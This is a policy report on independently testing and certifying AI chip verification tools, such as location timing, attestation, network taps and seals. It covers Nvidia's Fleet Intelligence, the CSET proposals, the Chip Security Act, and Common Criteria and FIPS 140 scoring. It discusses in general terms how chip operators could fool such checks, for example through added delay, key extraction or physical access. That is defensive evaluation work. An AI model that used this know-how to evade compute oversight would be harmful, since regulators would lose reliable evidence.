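# Independent red-team certification for AI verification hardware and software

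## AI verification tools and who vouches for them today

AI verification means checking an operator's claims about where its AI chips are and what they are doing, without having to trust the operator. The operator is the party that runs the chips, such as a cloud company, an AI laboratory or a state. The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which companies use to train and run large AI models, and the American company Nvidia designs most of the advanced ones. The relying party is whoever acts on the result of the check, such as an export control agency that wants to know whether a shipment of chips stayed in Malaysia, or a government that has agreed limits on AI training with a rival and wants to know whether the rival is complying.

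The claims to be verified vary. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, an essay by Amodo, a hardware engineering firm that builds verification tools, gives some examples. An operator might claim that its chips only run finished models and don't train new ones, that they are running a particular model that has passed certain evaluations, or that a training run uses code and data agreed beforehand.

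An AI verification tool is useful only if its operator cannot easily make it produce false evidence, and somebody has to find out how hard that is before a regulator or treaty partner relies on the tool. Today, the company that makes the tool usually vouches for it. One proposed alternative is independent red-team certification, in which outsiders attack the tool as a real cheat would and, if the tool passes, a responsible body formally says so.

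### The main tools

Location checks use the speed of light to work out the maximum distance between a chip and a server. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes the procedure in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A "landmark" server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, the chip proves its identity by replying with a message signed with a secret key stored inside it, and the server times the round trip. Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives after *t* milliseconds puts the chip at most 150 × *t* km away. Kuala Lumpur and Shenzhen are roughly 2,500 km apart, so a chip in Shenzhen needs at least 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Kuala Lumpur. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be in Shenzhen.

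Only a fast answer can establish roughly where a chip is. A slow one may come from a distant chip, a congested network or an operator who added delay on purpose, so it only gives an inspector a reason to look. Anyone relying on the result has to trust whoever runs the landmark servers and the maker that put the key into the chip, and has to assume that the key is still there. Tee and Happel point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that this assumption may not hold against an adversary with physical access. The system is fairly cheap. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in all.

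An attestation is a signed statement by hardware about its own identity, settings or software. It often comes from a trusted execution environment, a part of a chip designed to protect code and data from the machine's owner. The chip measures its own firmware or software and signs the measurements, and a checking service compares them with a list of expected values. A match means that a genuine chip was in a known state when it took the measurement. The attestation doesn't cover the chip's location or anything that happens on other machines. The relying party depends heavily on the chip's maker, which issues the keys, writes the list of expected values and often runs the checking service.

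Network taps require much less trust in the chip maker. A tap is a device on a cable that copies the traffic passing through it. The verifier records what goes into and out of a group of machines, re-runs a sample of that work with the declared model on a computer it trusts, and compares the results. Amodo is building a pilot of this kind on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Sampling keeps the amount of re-running manageable. If a fraction *f* of the recorded items are false, meaning they are not what the operator declared, and the verifier re-runs *n* items chosen at random, the chance of including at least one false item is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If one item in a hundred is false, 300 re-runs give a chance of about 95%. This is the chance of detection only if the tap recorded all the traffic and re-running a false item gives a different result. The relying party must therefore trust the tap's builder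 and installer, the machine that does the re-running, and somebody's assurance that no untapped cable leaves the room.

Power metering is cruder. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 hardware mechanisms for readiness and lists coarse power monitoring among those regulators could deploy now. Large training runs draw a lot of power for a long time. BLOOM, a large language model, used about 3,600 kWh a day in training, an average of 150 kW. But power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often they would raise a false alarm. The relying party also has to trust the meter and know that it covers every power supply to the building, including generators.

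The last type of tool is the tamper-evident enclosure, a box or seal that shows traces when someone opens it. On its own, an enclosure shows only whether someone has opened it, so its main use is to protect another tool inside. Ansari describes a proposed design in which a separate "guarantee processor" sits in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip and monitors all the instructions and data that pass to and from it. This would allow a count of the chip's calculations that the operator could not secretly reset. It would also concentrate the risk in one component, and Ansari places on-chip metering as a whole in the category that still needs research. He argues that governance hardware should aim for evidence of tampering, as nuclear inspectors do, because absolute tamper-proofing is the wrong standard. This approach depends partly on people, since a broken seal helps only if an inspector checks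 it.

### An attacker who owns the building

Most security products protect their owner. A bank that buys a firewall wants it to work and helps keep it secure. With AI verification, the party that may want to cheat is the one that holds the machine and controls who can physically reach it. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* makes it a design requirement that location checks be secure against adversaries with a strong motive to give false information about chips they possess.

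A test in which the attacker has only remote access therefore covers very little of the danger. The attackers who matter may open the case, practise on a second unit and take months over it. They also range from a reseller with a few hundred chips to a state. Ansari separates commercial actors, well-resourced non-state groups and states because a mechanism that stops one may not stop another. Failure is also harder to notice than it is for a bank, which will eventually find money missing if its firewall fails. A regulator whose verification tool has failed keeps receiving ordinary reports that every chip is where it should be.

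Operators also hold model weights, training data and customers' files, and they will not accept a monitoring device that copies these to a competitor or a foreign government. Amodo proposes that the parties agree on a narrow set of claims that outsiders can check and keep everything else hidden. Chinese authorities have raised questions about the security of Nvidia's chips, according to Transformer, and Nvidia responded that the chips contain no kill switches or backdoors. A thorough red-team test of a verification tool therefore serves both the relying party, which wants to know whether the operator can fool the tool, and the operator, which wants to know whether the tool can spy on it.

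### Testing, red-teaming, accreditation and certification

Four activities go by similar names, and in this field it matters which of them somebody has actually carried out.

Testing establishes whether a product does what its specification promises. Red-teaming means engaging people to attack the product as a real adversary would and report what they find. Ansari gives an example of how much the two can differ. Programs that look at power use, network traffic and processor load have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, in cooperative settings where nobody was trying to hide it. No one has systematically measured their accuracy when an operator disguises its work as something else.

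An official body accredits a laboratory by examining it and approving it to carry out a given type of evaluation. A responsible body certifies a product by formally stating that a named version of it passed stated tests. A company can have its product tested without a red team, and a laboratory's accreditation may not cover the attacks that matter. A certificate can also apply to the firm that runs a system without covering the strength of the system itself.

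### Fleet Intelligence

The largest tool of this kind with a public record is Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, which covers more than 100,000 data centre GPUs. By comparison, Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers moved over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025 alone. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it will require "neocloud" providers (companies that rent out GPU capacity) outside the United States to use the tool. It described Fleet Intelligence as a secure way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export control agency.

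In December 2025, Nvidia first described Fleet Intelligence as an optional service that customers would install themselves to watch for overheating, faults and idle machines, not as an enforcement tool. The company stressed that its GPUs have no hardware tracking technology. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, relays Bloomberg's view that the new compliance programme is a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls. Nvidia announced the programme the day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, faced Congress over chips that had reached China.

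Nvidia's technical introduction describes how the tool establishes identity. A small program, the agent, runs on the customer's machine and collects measurements from each GPU, which signs them with certificates that trace back to Nvidia. The measurements then go to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, which compares them with reference values that Nvidia generates when it builds the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on demand, but only on the two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, gets health monitoring without attestation. Nvidia's announcement does not break down the 100,000 GPUs by generation.

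The public documents are less clear about location, and a relying party that reads them today cannot tell whether "verify the location" means a physical measurement or an entry the operator typed into a form. In Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, a newly enrolled machine shows up as "Unassigned", and the customer then assigns it to a "compute zone" such as a data centre, a state or a country. Nvidia describes no check on that choice. The tool may do more than the guide covers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* cites a Reuters report that the software can estimate a GPU's position from the timing of its communication with Nvidia's servers. At the time of that report, Nvidia had shown this only in confidence and had not formally confirmed it.

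No laboratory or research group appears to have published an independent security test of Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia mentions none in the announcement's passage on the tool, the technical introduction or the user guide. It has published the agent's source code so that others can audit it, which mainly helps customers who want to see what data leaves their machines. The agent matters less to a relying party than Nvidia's service does, because the agent runs on a computer that the operator controls, and the service produces the verdict using Nvidia's own keys and reference values.

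### The case for leaving it to the maker

There is a serious argument for Nvidia vouching for its own verification tools. Nvidia knows its hardware better than anyone else. The reference values come from its firmware builds, so no outsider could write an authoritative list without it, and the company says it drew on experience from running hundreds of thousands of GPUs in its own cloud. A tester who starts from public documentation would spend months learning what Nvidia's engineers already know.

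The maker can also move quickly. Nvidia went from describing an unfinished tool to requiring it for a class of customers in about a year, while the Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress that would require location checks, has been pending since May 2025. The tool is free to its users, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026).

Another concern is secrecy, because a thorough red team may want design documents, firmware source and details of how the maker handles its signing keys. These are trade secrets, and some would also be useful to a smuggler. Each additional organisation that holds them could leak them.

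Perhaps the best argument against long and expensive certification is that a tool doesn't need to be unbreakable if its output only tells inspectors where to look. If smugglers could fool it half the time, it would still point to 500 of every 1,000 diverted chips, and a false alarm would mean only one wasted visit. On this view, certification would delay a useful tool to fix a weakness that hardly matters.

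The points about knowledge and secrecy are good reasons for the maker to take part in any evaluation, but they do not show that the maker should be the only judge, because an outside team can work under a confidentiality agreement. Speed is a real advantage, and any certification scheme would lose some of it.

The argument that the output is only a lead is harder to answer, but it depends on two assumptions. The first is that failures are random. Software failures usually aren't, because a group that finds a way to evade detection on one chip can probably use it on every chip of that type. The tool would then catch almost none of that group's chips, while still catching clumsier smugglers. Grunewald told Transformer that smuggled shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000 at a time, and the people behind the largest can best afford to look for such a method. The second assumption is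 that people will keep treating the output as a lead. Martin quotes a vice president at a server seller with business in Malaysia, who said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to do so helps get customers approved for GPUs. If buyers and officials come to see the tool as a way to get approval, a clean report will work as a clearance, and the tool will have to meet a much higher standard than if it only flagged people.

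Nvidia's incentives matter too, because it earns its money from selling the chips whose whereabouts it would be certifying. In 2025, Huang said there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion, according to Transformer. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee he believes smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. This doesn't suggest that Fleet Intelligence is a bad tool, but it does suggest that Nvidia's word on where its chips end up was unreliable quite recently.

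### What CSET proposes

The most careful public assessment of location tools is *Tracking AI Chips*, which Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published in September 2026. They judged each method on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. In the interview with Tavenner, Feldgoise lists the five categories they examined: physical inspections, mail inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools, and geolocation, which includes satellite positioning and signal timing. Only physical inspections and signal timing met all four criteria, and every other method fell short on security.

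Based on Nvidia's user guide, Fleet Intelligence looks more like an inventory management tool with attestation added than a signal-timing system. If the timing feature that Reuters reported is in service, the tool belongs in the signal-timing category, which is the better one. Whether it would pass CSET's screen depends on which category it belongs in, and Nvidia could settle this by publishing how the location feature works.

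Like the makers, CSET expects location checks to help by producing leads and raising smugglers' costs, and its researchers do not claim that the checks would stop smuggling. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing did. The researchers still want inspectors to follow up the leads. They also warn that policymakers have given too little attention to the mechanisms' "significant shortcomings", which limit their net value. Feldgoise thinks it is impossible to know how much smuggling the added cost would deter.

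CSET departs from present practice on who should run the system. It wants one entity to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, however often the chip changes hands, and accepts that this could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. But it thinks the landmark and reporting servers should belong to a third party certified by BIS, to avoid conflicts of interest, so Nvidia would no longer do the measuring.

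Under CSET's proposal, the key inside the chip and the firmware that responds to the signal would still be Nvidia's, and even an honest server operator cannot detect a flaw in either. BIS would certify that the company running the servers is independent and competent, not that attackers had tried to fool the system and failed. CSET proposes that regulators start with a flexible rule that lets each company choose its own method, so that industry can "develop, test, and evaluate solutions". BIS could then mandate the best method. The same firms that do the testing now would therefore do the first round.

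### The Chip Security Act and the word "untested"

The Chip Security Act would make location checks a legal duty rather than a company policy, but it had not become law by early December 2026. Its backers hope to attach it to the annual defence bill, a move Beijing denounced in July, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee have each passed a version of the defence bill, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. In mid-November, senators were considering whether to include the Act and two other chip security bills in the defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), citing Politico, reported that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled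 support for a slate of chip bills on 3 December.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main passages of the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, would have to require exported advanced chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that enables "reliable verification" of whether they have been diverted. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or physical, and periodic on-site audits would count. A separate rule, due by the same deadline, would require reports to BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, or when there is evidence of tampering. Commerce would also assess stronger mechanisms within two years and could require them up to two years after that.

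None of the passages that Rehman quotes requires anyone to attack a mechanism before Commerce relies on it. The standard is reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are feasible on the day of enactment, and the department decides what counts as reliable. The tampering reports are useful, but they come after the fact and cover only the attempts that someone notices. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the campaign group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, and its companion material explain that companies, not the government, would have to show that their chips remain in authorised places.

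Chip makers word their main public objection as a concern about testing. In a March 2026 letter, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. The claim of infeasibility now looks weaker. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that of course they could do the tracking. Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this. Eight months after the association's letter, Nvidia made its own tool compulsory for some customers.

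The objection that location verification is "untested" is stronger than it may look. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund answers that it is "proven technology", and Transformer reports a successful demonstration on H100 chips. Both sides can be right, because a demonstration shows that the method works when everyone cooperates, and nobody has yet published results for a deployed system whose operator was trying to beat it. The objection applies equally to Fleet Intelligence and to anything Congress might require, and it supports outside testing at least as much as it counts against the bill. The association's members could do more than anyone to answer it, since they make the hardware a red team would need. If the bill passes this month in the form Rehman quotes, Commerce will have until December 2027 to impose the first mechanisms, so any independent red-teaming done before people rely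 on them must fit within those twelve months.

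## How accredited laboratories certify products under Common Criteria and FIPS 140

Independent security testing is well established, and much of it follows two official systems. Common Criteria is an international framework under which approved laboratories evaluate almost any kind of security product, from passport chips to operating systems. FIPS 140 is a US and Canadian standard for cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that hold secret keys and use them to encrypt or sign. Nvidia has had products certified under both, so its certificates show how the systems work and how much of a tool like Fleet Intelligence they could cover.

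### One product's route through Common Criteria

In February 2026, the Dutch Common Criteria scheme certified Nvidia's DRIVE OS Virtualization Software, which runs programs on a car's computer in separate virtual machines so that they can't interfere with each other. The source is *NVIDIA DRIVE OS Virtualization Software v6.0.9.3.1*, an entry in sec-certs, a certificate database that researchers at Masaryk University maintain.

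Common Criteria certification usually begins with a protection profile, a document in which buyers, often together with makers and laboratories, set out what a type of product must protect, against whom and under what conditions. The evaluation firm atsec (2024) describes Common Criteria as a shared language with catalogues of standard requirements, and the writers of a profile pick from those catalogues. Profiles are optional, and the database lists none for DRIVE OS, so Nvidia decided for itself what the product had to do.

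A maker sets out its claims in a second document, the security target. Nvidia's is 59 pages long. Its claims mostly concern which virtual machine may read, write or execute what, and whether the software stays in a secure state when something fails. The security target also defines the "target of evaluation", which is exactly what the laboratory will examine. Here it is version 6.0.9.3.1 of the virtualization software. Nvidia put one kind of attack out of scope, in which an attacker gets a virtual machine to run malicious instructions inside itself. That is a reasonable limit for software whose job is to keep virtual machines apart, but readers can't infer it from the product's name and rating.

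The laboratory, SGS Brightsight, then did the evaluation. At the level Nvidia chose, an evaluator first checks that the security target makes sense, then studies the design, part of the source code, the manuals and how the maker develops and delivers the product. The evaluator repeats a sample of the maker's own tests, adds new ones, then looks for weaknesses and tries to exploit them. *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), the Common Criteria manual for evaluators, sets out the minimum they must do at each stage.

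A certification body supervises the laboratory, reviews its technical report and decides whether to issue a certificate. For DRIVE OS, the public can read a one-page certificate, an 11-page certification report and the security target, but the laboratory's technical report normally stays confidential. The certificate is valid until February 2031 and covers only the version listed on it.

### What a higher assurance level adds

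DRIVE OS is certified at "EAL4+". EAL stands for evaluation assurance level, and Common Criteria (2022) defines seven levels. The plus sign means that the maker added a requirement that EAL4 doesn't include, in this case a basic procedure for handling reported flaws. The last column of the table gives the pass mark for attack resistance, on a points scale explained in the next part.

| Level | Official description | Main addition | Minimum score of any working attack |
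|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | Tests against the specification, possible without the maker's help | 10 |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | Design information and the maker's test results | 10 |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Fuller test coverage, controls on the development site | 10 |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Detailed design and some source code, or the hardware equivalent | 14 |
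| EAL5 | Semi-formally designed and tested | Design descriptions in a restricted, precise notation | 20 |
| EAL6 | Semi-formally verified design and tested | A mathematical model of selected security rules | 25 |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | Mathematical design descriptions, and a repeat of all the maker's tests | 25 |

A higher level means that the laboratory examines the same claims more thoroughly. If Nvidia took its security target to EAL7, it would have to supply far more evidence about the design and the laboratory would do far more work, but the inside of each virtual machine would still be out of scope. Similarly, a location tool could earn EAL7 for the claim that no software can read its secret key, without making any claim about whether the locations it reports are true. A relying party therefore has to read the security target to find out which claims the level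 applies to.

The type of product also affects which level it can reach. According to Common Criteria, EAL4 is the highest level likely to be economically feasible for an existing product line, and EAL7 is practical only for products with a narrow security function that suits mathematical analysis. A data centre GPU is an existing and very complicated product. A purpose-built network tap or meter would be a much better candidate for the upper levels, because its designers could plan for the evaluation from the start and keep the design small.

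### How a laboratory scores an attack

Vulnerability analysis, the part of the evaluation closest to red-teaming, has five grades of its own. In the lowest two, which apply up to EAL3, evaluators are expected to know the public bulletins about flaws in similar products, but not specific conference papers or university theses. From EAL4 upwards, they search those too. At EAL4 they follow up whatever looks suspicious in the design documents, and from EAL5 they plan the search in advance and cover all the design evidence. The analysis excludes mathematical weaknesses in the encryption algorithms themselves at every level.

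When an attack works, the evaluator estimates what it would take to find and carry out by adding up points for five factors. The total is the attack potential. A high total means the attack is hard, which is good for the maker. The table gives the range for each factor and two sets of scores for an invented attack, not based on any real product or technique. The attacker is an outsider who must reach the machine unnoticed in the first set, and an operator who owns the machine in the second.

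| Factor | Range of points | Outsider | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 (up to a day) to 19 (over six months) | 2 (two weeks) | 2 |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) to 8 (experts in several fields) | 3 (proficient) | 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) to 11 (known to a few individuals) | 3 (shared under a confidentiality agreement) | 3 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 (unlimited access) to 10 (difficult) | 4 (moderate) | 0 (unlimited) |
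| Equipment | 0 (standard) to 9 (several custom-made types) | 4 (specialised) | 4 |
| **Total** | | **16** | **12** |

Common Criteria sorts total scores into bands of attack potential: "Basic" (up to 9), "Enhanced-Basic" (10 to 13), "Moderate" (14 to 19), "High" (20 to 24) and "Beyond High" (25 or more). A product fails at every level if an attack in the Basic band succeeds against it. It fails at EAL4 if a successful attack scores below 14, and at EAL5 if one scores below 20. The invented attack scores 16 for the outsider, so the product can still pass at EAL4 but not at EAL5. The same attack scores 12 for the operator, so the product fails at EAL4.

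So the same flaw can lead to opposite verdicts depending on who the attacker is assumed to be, which the security target determines by describing the product's surroundings. The methodology lets an evaluator treat an attack as impossible if the surroundings prevent it. It gives the example of a site where regular patrols would catch an intruder who needed two weeks at the machine. This is sensible for a bank's data centre, but the guards around an AI verification tool may work for the party that wants to cheat. A certificate that assumed their loyalty would give very little assurance to an export control agency.

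The scale's highest pass mark, 25 points, is also too low for this kind of attacker. Suppose an operator needs one expert (6 points), four months (13), documents that the maker shares under a confidentiality agreement (3) and specialised equipment (4). Unlimited access adds no points, so the total is 26. An evaluator could confirm that this attack works and still pass the product at EAL7, because the attack scores above 25. A state or a large smuggling ring could easily afford such an attack.

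The problem is more with the numbers than the method. Common Criteria states that the point values "are not mathematically proven" and allows certification bodies to adjust them for a particular technology. It also notes that several weaknesses that each score as hard to exploit may together allow an easier attack. A regulator that wanted certificates for AI verification tools could set a higher pass mark and require every evaluation to assume unlimited access.

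Europe already uses adjusted tables for some hardware. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, publishes *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2025) and a companion guide for larger devices in protective casings. The smartcard method scores an attack twice, once for discovering it and once for repeating it on another card, while the general method combines the two. Separate scores would be more informative for AI chips, since an operator with 10,000 GPUs may be willing to spend a year on the first GPU if the rest take an hour each.

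O'Donoghue (2026), who chairs the group of attack specialists at GlobalPlatform, a standards organisation for secure chips, says in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* that laboratories use the smartcard method in places it was never meant for, including trusted execution environments, because there are no accepted alternatives. He objects that the method concentrates on physical attacks, when remote ones matter more for connected devices, and that it hardly considers attacks made up of several parts. It was also developed around cards that often share a secret key, so losing one key can compromise a whole class of cards. In a trusted execution environment, each device usually has its own key, so losing one compromises the whole class only if the method of extracting it works easily on other devices.

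The first complaint is much weaker for AI verification, where the attacker has physical access to the hardware. The other two apply in full. An evaluator of a GPU's attestation would most want to know how much of the work of an attack an operator would have to repeat for each additional chip.

### FIPS 140-3 and the H100

FIPS 140-3, the current version of the standard, is narrower than Common Criteria. It covers whether a module uses approved cryptography correctly and protects its keys. Testing has two stages. First, a server at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sends inputs to the maker's implementation of the algorithms and compares the outputs with the correct ones. Then a laboratory accredited by NIST checks the whole module against a fixed list of requirements. These cover who can use which functions, how the module creates, stores and erases keys, whether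 it tests itself at start-up, and how well it resists physical tampering.

The laboratory's report then goes to the Cryptographic Module Validation Program, which NIST runs jointly with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. NIST's *IUT List* (2026) shows the modules that laboratories are still testing, and a second public list shows those whose reports have arrived. According to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for a security module in Amazon's Nitro cards, which manage the servers in its cloud, the module waited for a reviewer, then went through review in April and May 2026. Resolving comments took nine days with the laboratory and two weeks with the programme, and the module reached the final stage on 5 June.

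The standard has four levels, and the physical protection it requires rises steeply between them:

- Level 1 requires production-quality components and no special protection against someone who opens the case.
- At Level 2, physical interference has to leave visible traces, for example on seals or coatings, and the casing must hide what is inside.
- Level 3 adds a strong enclosure, with circuits that erase the secret keys when someone opens a cover or door. The laboratory also checks that extreme temperatures and voltages don't weaken the module.
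- At Level 4, a complete protective envelope must detect an intrusion from any direction and erase the keys immediately. The module must also resist attempts to make it malfunction on purpose.

Nvidia's H100 GPU has FIPS 140 certificate number 5446, at Level 2, according to *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*, a notice by Corsec, the consultancy that helped Nvidia obtain it. Sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* shows the chip on the list of modules in testing since 22 February 2024. The February 2026 edition of NIST's *FIPS 140 Series Consolidated Validation Certificate* ends at number 5164, so the H100's certificate must have been issued later, at least two years after testing began.

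An accredited laboratory has tested the cryptographic module of the H100, a mainstream AI chip, and two governments have accepted the result. A relying party can conclude from this outside testing that the module uses approved algorithms that give correct answers and that it met the standard's rules on handling keys. These properties matter for attestation because a signed statement can be trusted only if the key that signed it is protected.

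The certificate provides much less assurance about cheating. Under Level 2 protection, interference leaves traces, but a regulator learns of them only if an inspector looks. FIPS 140-3 also has no equivalent of the Common Criteria vulnerability analysis, in which an evaluator searches for weaknesses that nobody listed beforehand. The standard sets no requirements for where a chip is or what work it does. NIST (2025) also cautions that a product may claim compliance only while it uses the validated version of the module, and that neither government offers a warranty.

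### Which states accept whose certificates

Around thirty states belong to the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, including the United States, Japan, India and Malaysia. Some of them issue certificates, and all agree to recognise the certificates issued by the others, so a maker can sell in many countries without a separate evaluation for each. *Security certification research highlighted at the International Common Criteria Conference* (Ukrop, 2025) calls Common Criteria "the widest available mutual recognition of secure IT products".

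Common Criteria members recognise one another's ordinary certificates only up to EAL2, even if the laboratory worked to a higher level. Recognition can extend to EAL4 if the product meets a "collaborative" protection profile, written jointly by an international group of makers, laboratories and government agencies. Nvidia's certificate for DRIVE OS is not based on such a profile, so an American or Japanese agency is bound to recognise the Dutch evaluation only up to EAL2. This is a low level that tests resistance only to attackers with Basic potential, so a product can pass even if it is vulnerable to attacks that score 10 points or more.

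The European Union's Common Criteria scheme, the EUCC, replaced the separate national schemes in February 2025, and a certificate from one member state is valid in all of them. Manufacturers may not assess their own products. The scheme's two levels, "substantial" and "high", follow the grades of vulnerability analysis. "High" starts at the grade that EAL4 requires, which has a pass mark of 14 points. Common Criteria calls this grade resistance to Enhanced-Basic attackers, so the same result may appear as "high" on an EU certificate and "Enhanced-Basic" in the laboratory's report.

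FIPS 140 has no recognition treaty this broad. The United States and Canada issue its certificates jointly, and buyers in other countries accept them by choice.

China does not belong to the Common Criteria arrangement. This may not matter much for export controls, since the party relying on the certificate is American and many of the chips are in places like Malaysia. For an agreement between the United States and China, it means that both sides could adopt the existing system's method, but they have no certificate that both already accept.

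### The case for extending the system to AI verification

The laboratories' experience may be the best reason to use them. Smartcard evaluators have spent decades testing products whose holder may be the attacker. A pay-television subscriber might try to extract the secret key from a card to watch for free, and a bank may unknowingly issue cards to fraudsters. An AI chip in a smuggler's data centre poses the same basic problem, but is far more complicated than a smartcard chip. Laboratories with the equipment and staff for this work already exist, and a new certification programme built from scratch would probably try to hire the same people.

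These laboratories also handle the secrecy problem with confidentiality agreements. Makers routinely show them design documents and source code under these agreements, even though competitors use the same laboratories. Nvidia has already given a Dutch laboratory such material for DRIVE OS, so it would be hard for the company to argue that no outsider can safely see how its location checks work.

Certification can also have legal standing. US federal agencies that use cryptography to protect sensitive information already have to buy modules with FIPS 140 validation. The Bureau of Industry and Security could write a rule that names a standard, a protection profile and a level, and compliance would then depend on whether a company had the certificate. By contrast, the Chip Security Act's term "reliable verification" leaves officials to judge each mechanism afresh, and a company that disagrees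 with them has no agreed test to cite.

Repeatability protects both sides in such a dispute. The laboratory's algorithm tests should give the same result whichever laboratory runs them. Some protection profiles extend this idea to other parts of an evaluation by spelling out each step. *Evaluation Activities for collaborative Protection Profile for Dedicated Security Component* (Dedicated Security Component iTC, 2024) rewords parts of the general methodology to make evaluators' actions more objective and repeatable. If the evaluator can't complete one of the steps, the product fails. The maker therefore knows in advance what its product must pass, and the laboratory has less room to be lenient with a good customer.

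Repeatable tests follow a list of steps, which by definition leaves out new attacks. The methodology states that when an evaluator comes across a weakness by chance, the discovery depends on that person's experience, and another evaluator might not reproduce it. The most repeatable parts of certification are therefore the least like red-teaming. A programme that kept only those parts would be fair to the makers but give a regulator little information about what a clever operator could do.

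On balance, the case for laboratory certification is persuasive for components similar to those laboratories already test, such as key storage, firmware that starts up securely, and sealed enclosures. It is weaker for complete verification tools because nobody has yet specified what a laboratory should test them for.

### What fits AI hardware and what is missing

The closest existing profile is for dedicated security components, which are separate hardware with their own firmware that protect a device's keys and identity. It covers attestation and the root of trust, the first component in the chain, on which all the others rely. Because the profile is collaborative, members of the recognition arrangement accept certificates based on it. But the technical community wrote it with phones and similar devices in mind, and it requires only the lowest grade of vulnerability analysis. The evaluator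 looks for flaws using public reports, a list of possible flaws from the technical community, the evaluation team's own hypotheses and automated tools. This would be a reasonable first check on the part of a GPU that handles keys, but it would provide almost no evidence that the part could withstand an attack by a state.

FIPS 140-3 Levels 3 and 4 already set requirements for sealed enclosures, and ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) gives laboratories a way to score physical attacks on them. Both cover the sealed "guarantee processor" that Ansari describes, which is probably the proposed AI verification tool that existing methods fit best.

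*Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) is a wider survey, covering 84 standards from 19 organisations that bear on hardware verification of AI. Its numbers need caution because it was a student project, under a mentor from IAPS, and AI tools found and rated most of the material. Some of the notes in its final list are also clearly attached to the wrong entries. For example, the note beside the ISO edition of Common Criteria describes the isolation of virtual machines. The broad pattern is still informative. Only 12 of the 84 standards apply specifically to GPUs, while 19 focus on ordinary processors and 47 don't depend on the type of chip. Ten concern product testing, and Ruiloba Portilla rates only three of those as highly relevant.

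Many of the most relevant standards define formats and procedures for attestation, such as how a device should package its signed measurements and how a checking service should report its result. They help machines from different makers work together and give evaluators something precise to test against. However, they do not specify attacks for evaluators to try, and a device can follow the format perfectly while reporting false measurements.

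The survey's more specific gaps concern what happens after attestation. Ruiloba Portilla found one standard on protecting software while it runs, and it had little relevance to AI verification. None of the 84 standards covers tamper-evident logs of a server's activity, or the sampling and re-running of recorded work, including how much statistical confidence is enough. A laboratory that received a network tap like Amodo's would know how to test the box and the keys inside it, but would have no standard for deciding whether the tap's results about an operator's work are reliable. No protection profile covers the timing of location checks either, so a laboratory would rely on whatever the maker chose to claim in its security target.

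Existing certificates likewise cover components. Besides the H100, Nvidia has a security module for Vera, the processor it pairs with its newest GPUs, in the queue for FIPS 140-3. The *FIPS 140 MIP entry* from sec-certs shows that the module's review began in September 2026. AMD's Versal, a family of programmable chips with some AI uses, is on NIST's list of modules in testing. No data centre AI accelerator appears to hold a Common Criteria certificate. Nvidia's certificate for DRIVE OS covers car software, although it shows that the company can pass an EAL4 evaluation when its customers want one.

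This creates a mismatch for Fleet Intelligence, which does not check attestations from the H100's generation. Even a full set of certificates for the newer chips would not cover Nvidia's attestation service, its list of expected firmware values or whatever method it uses to determine location, unless someone added them to the scope.

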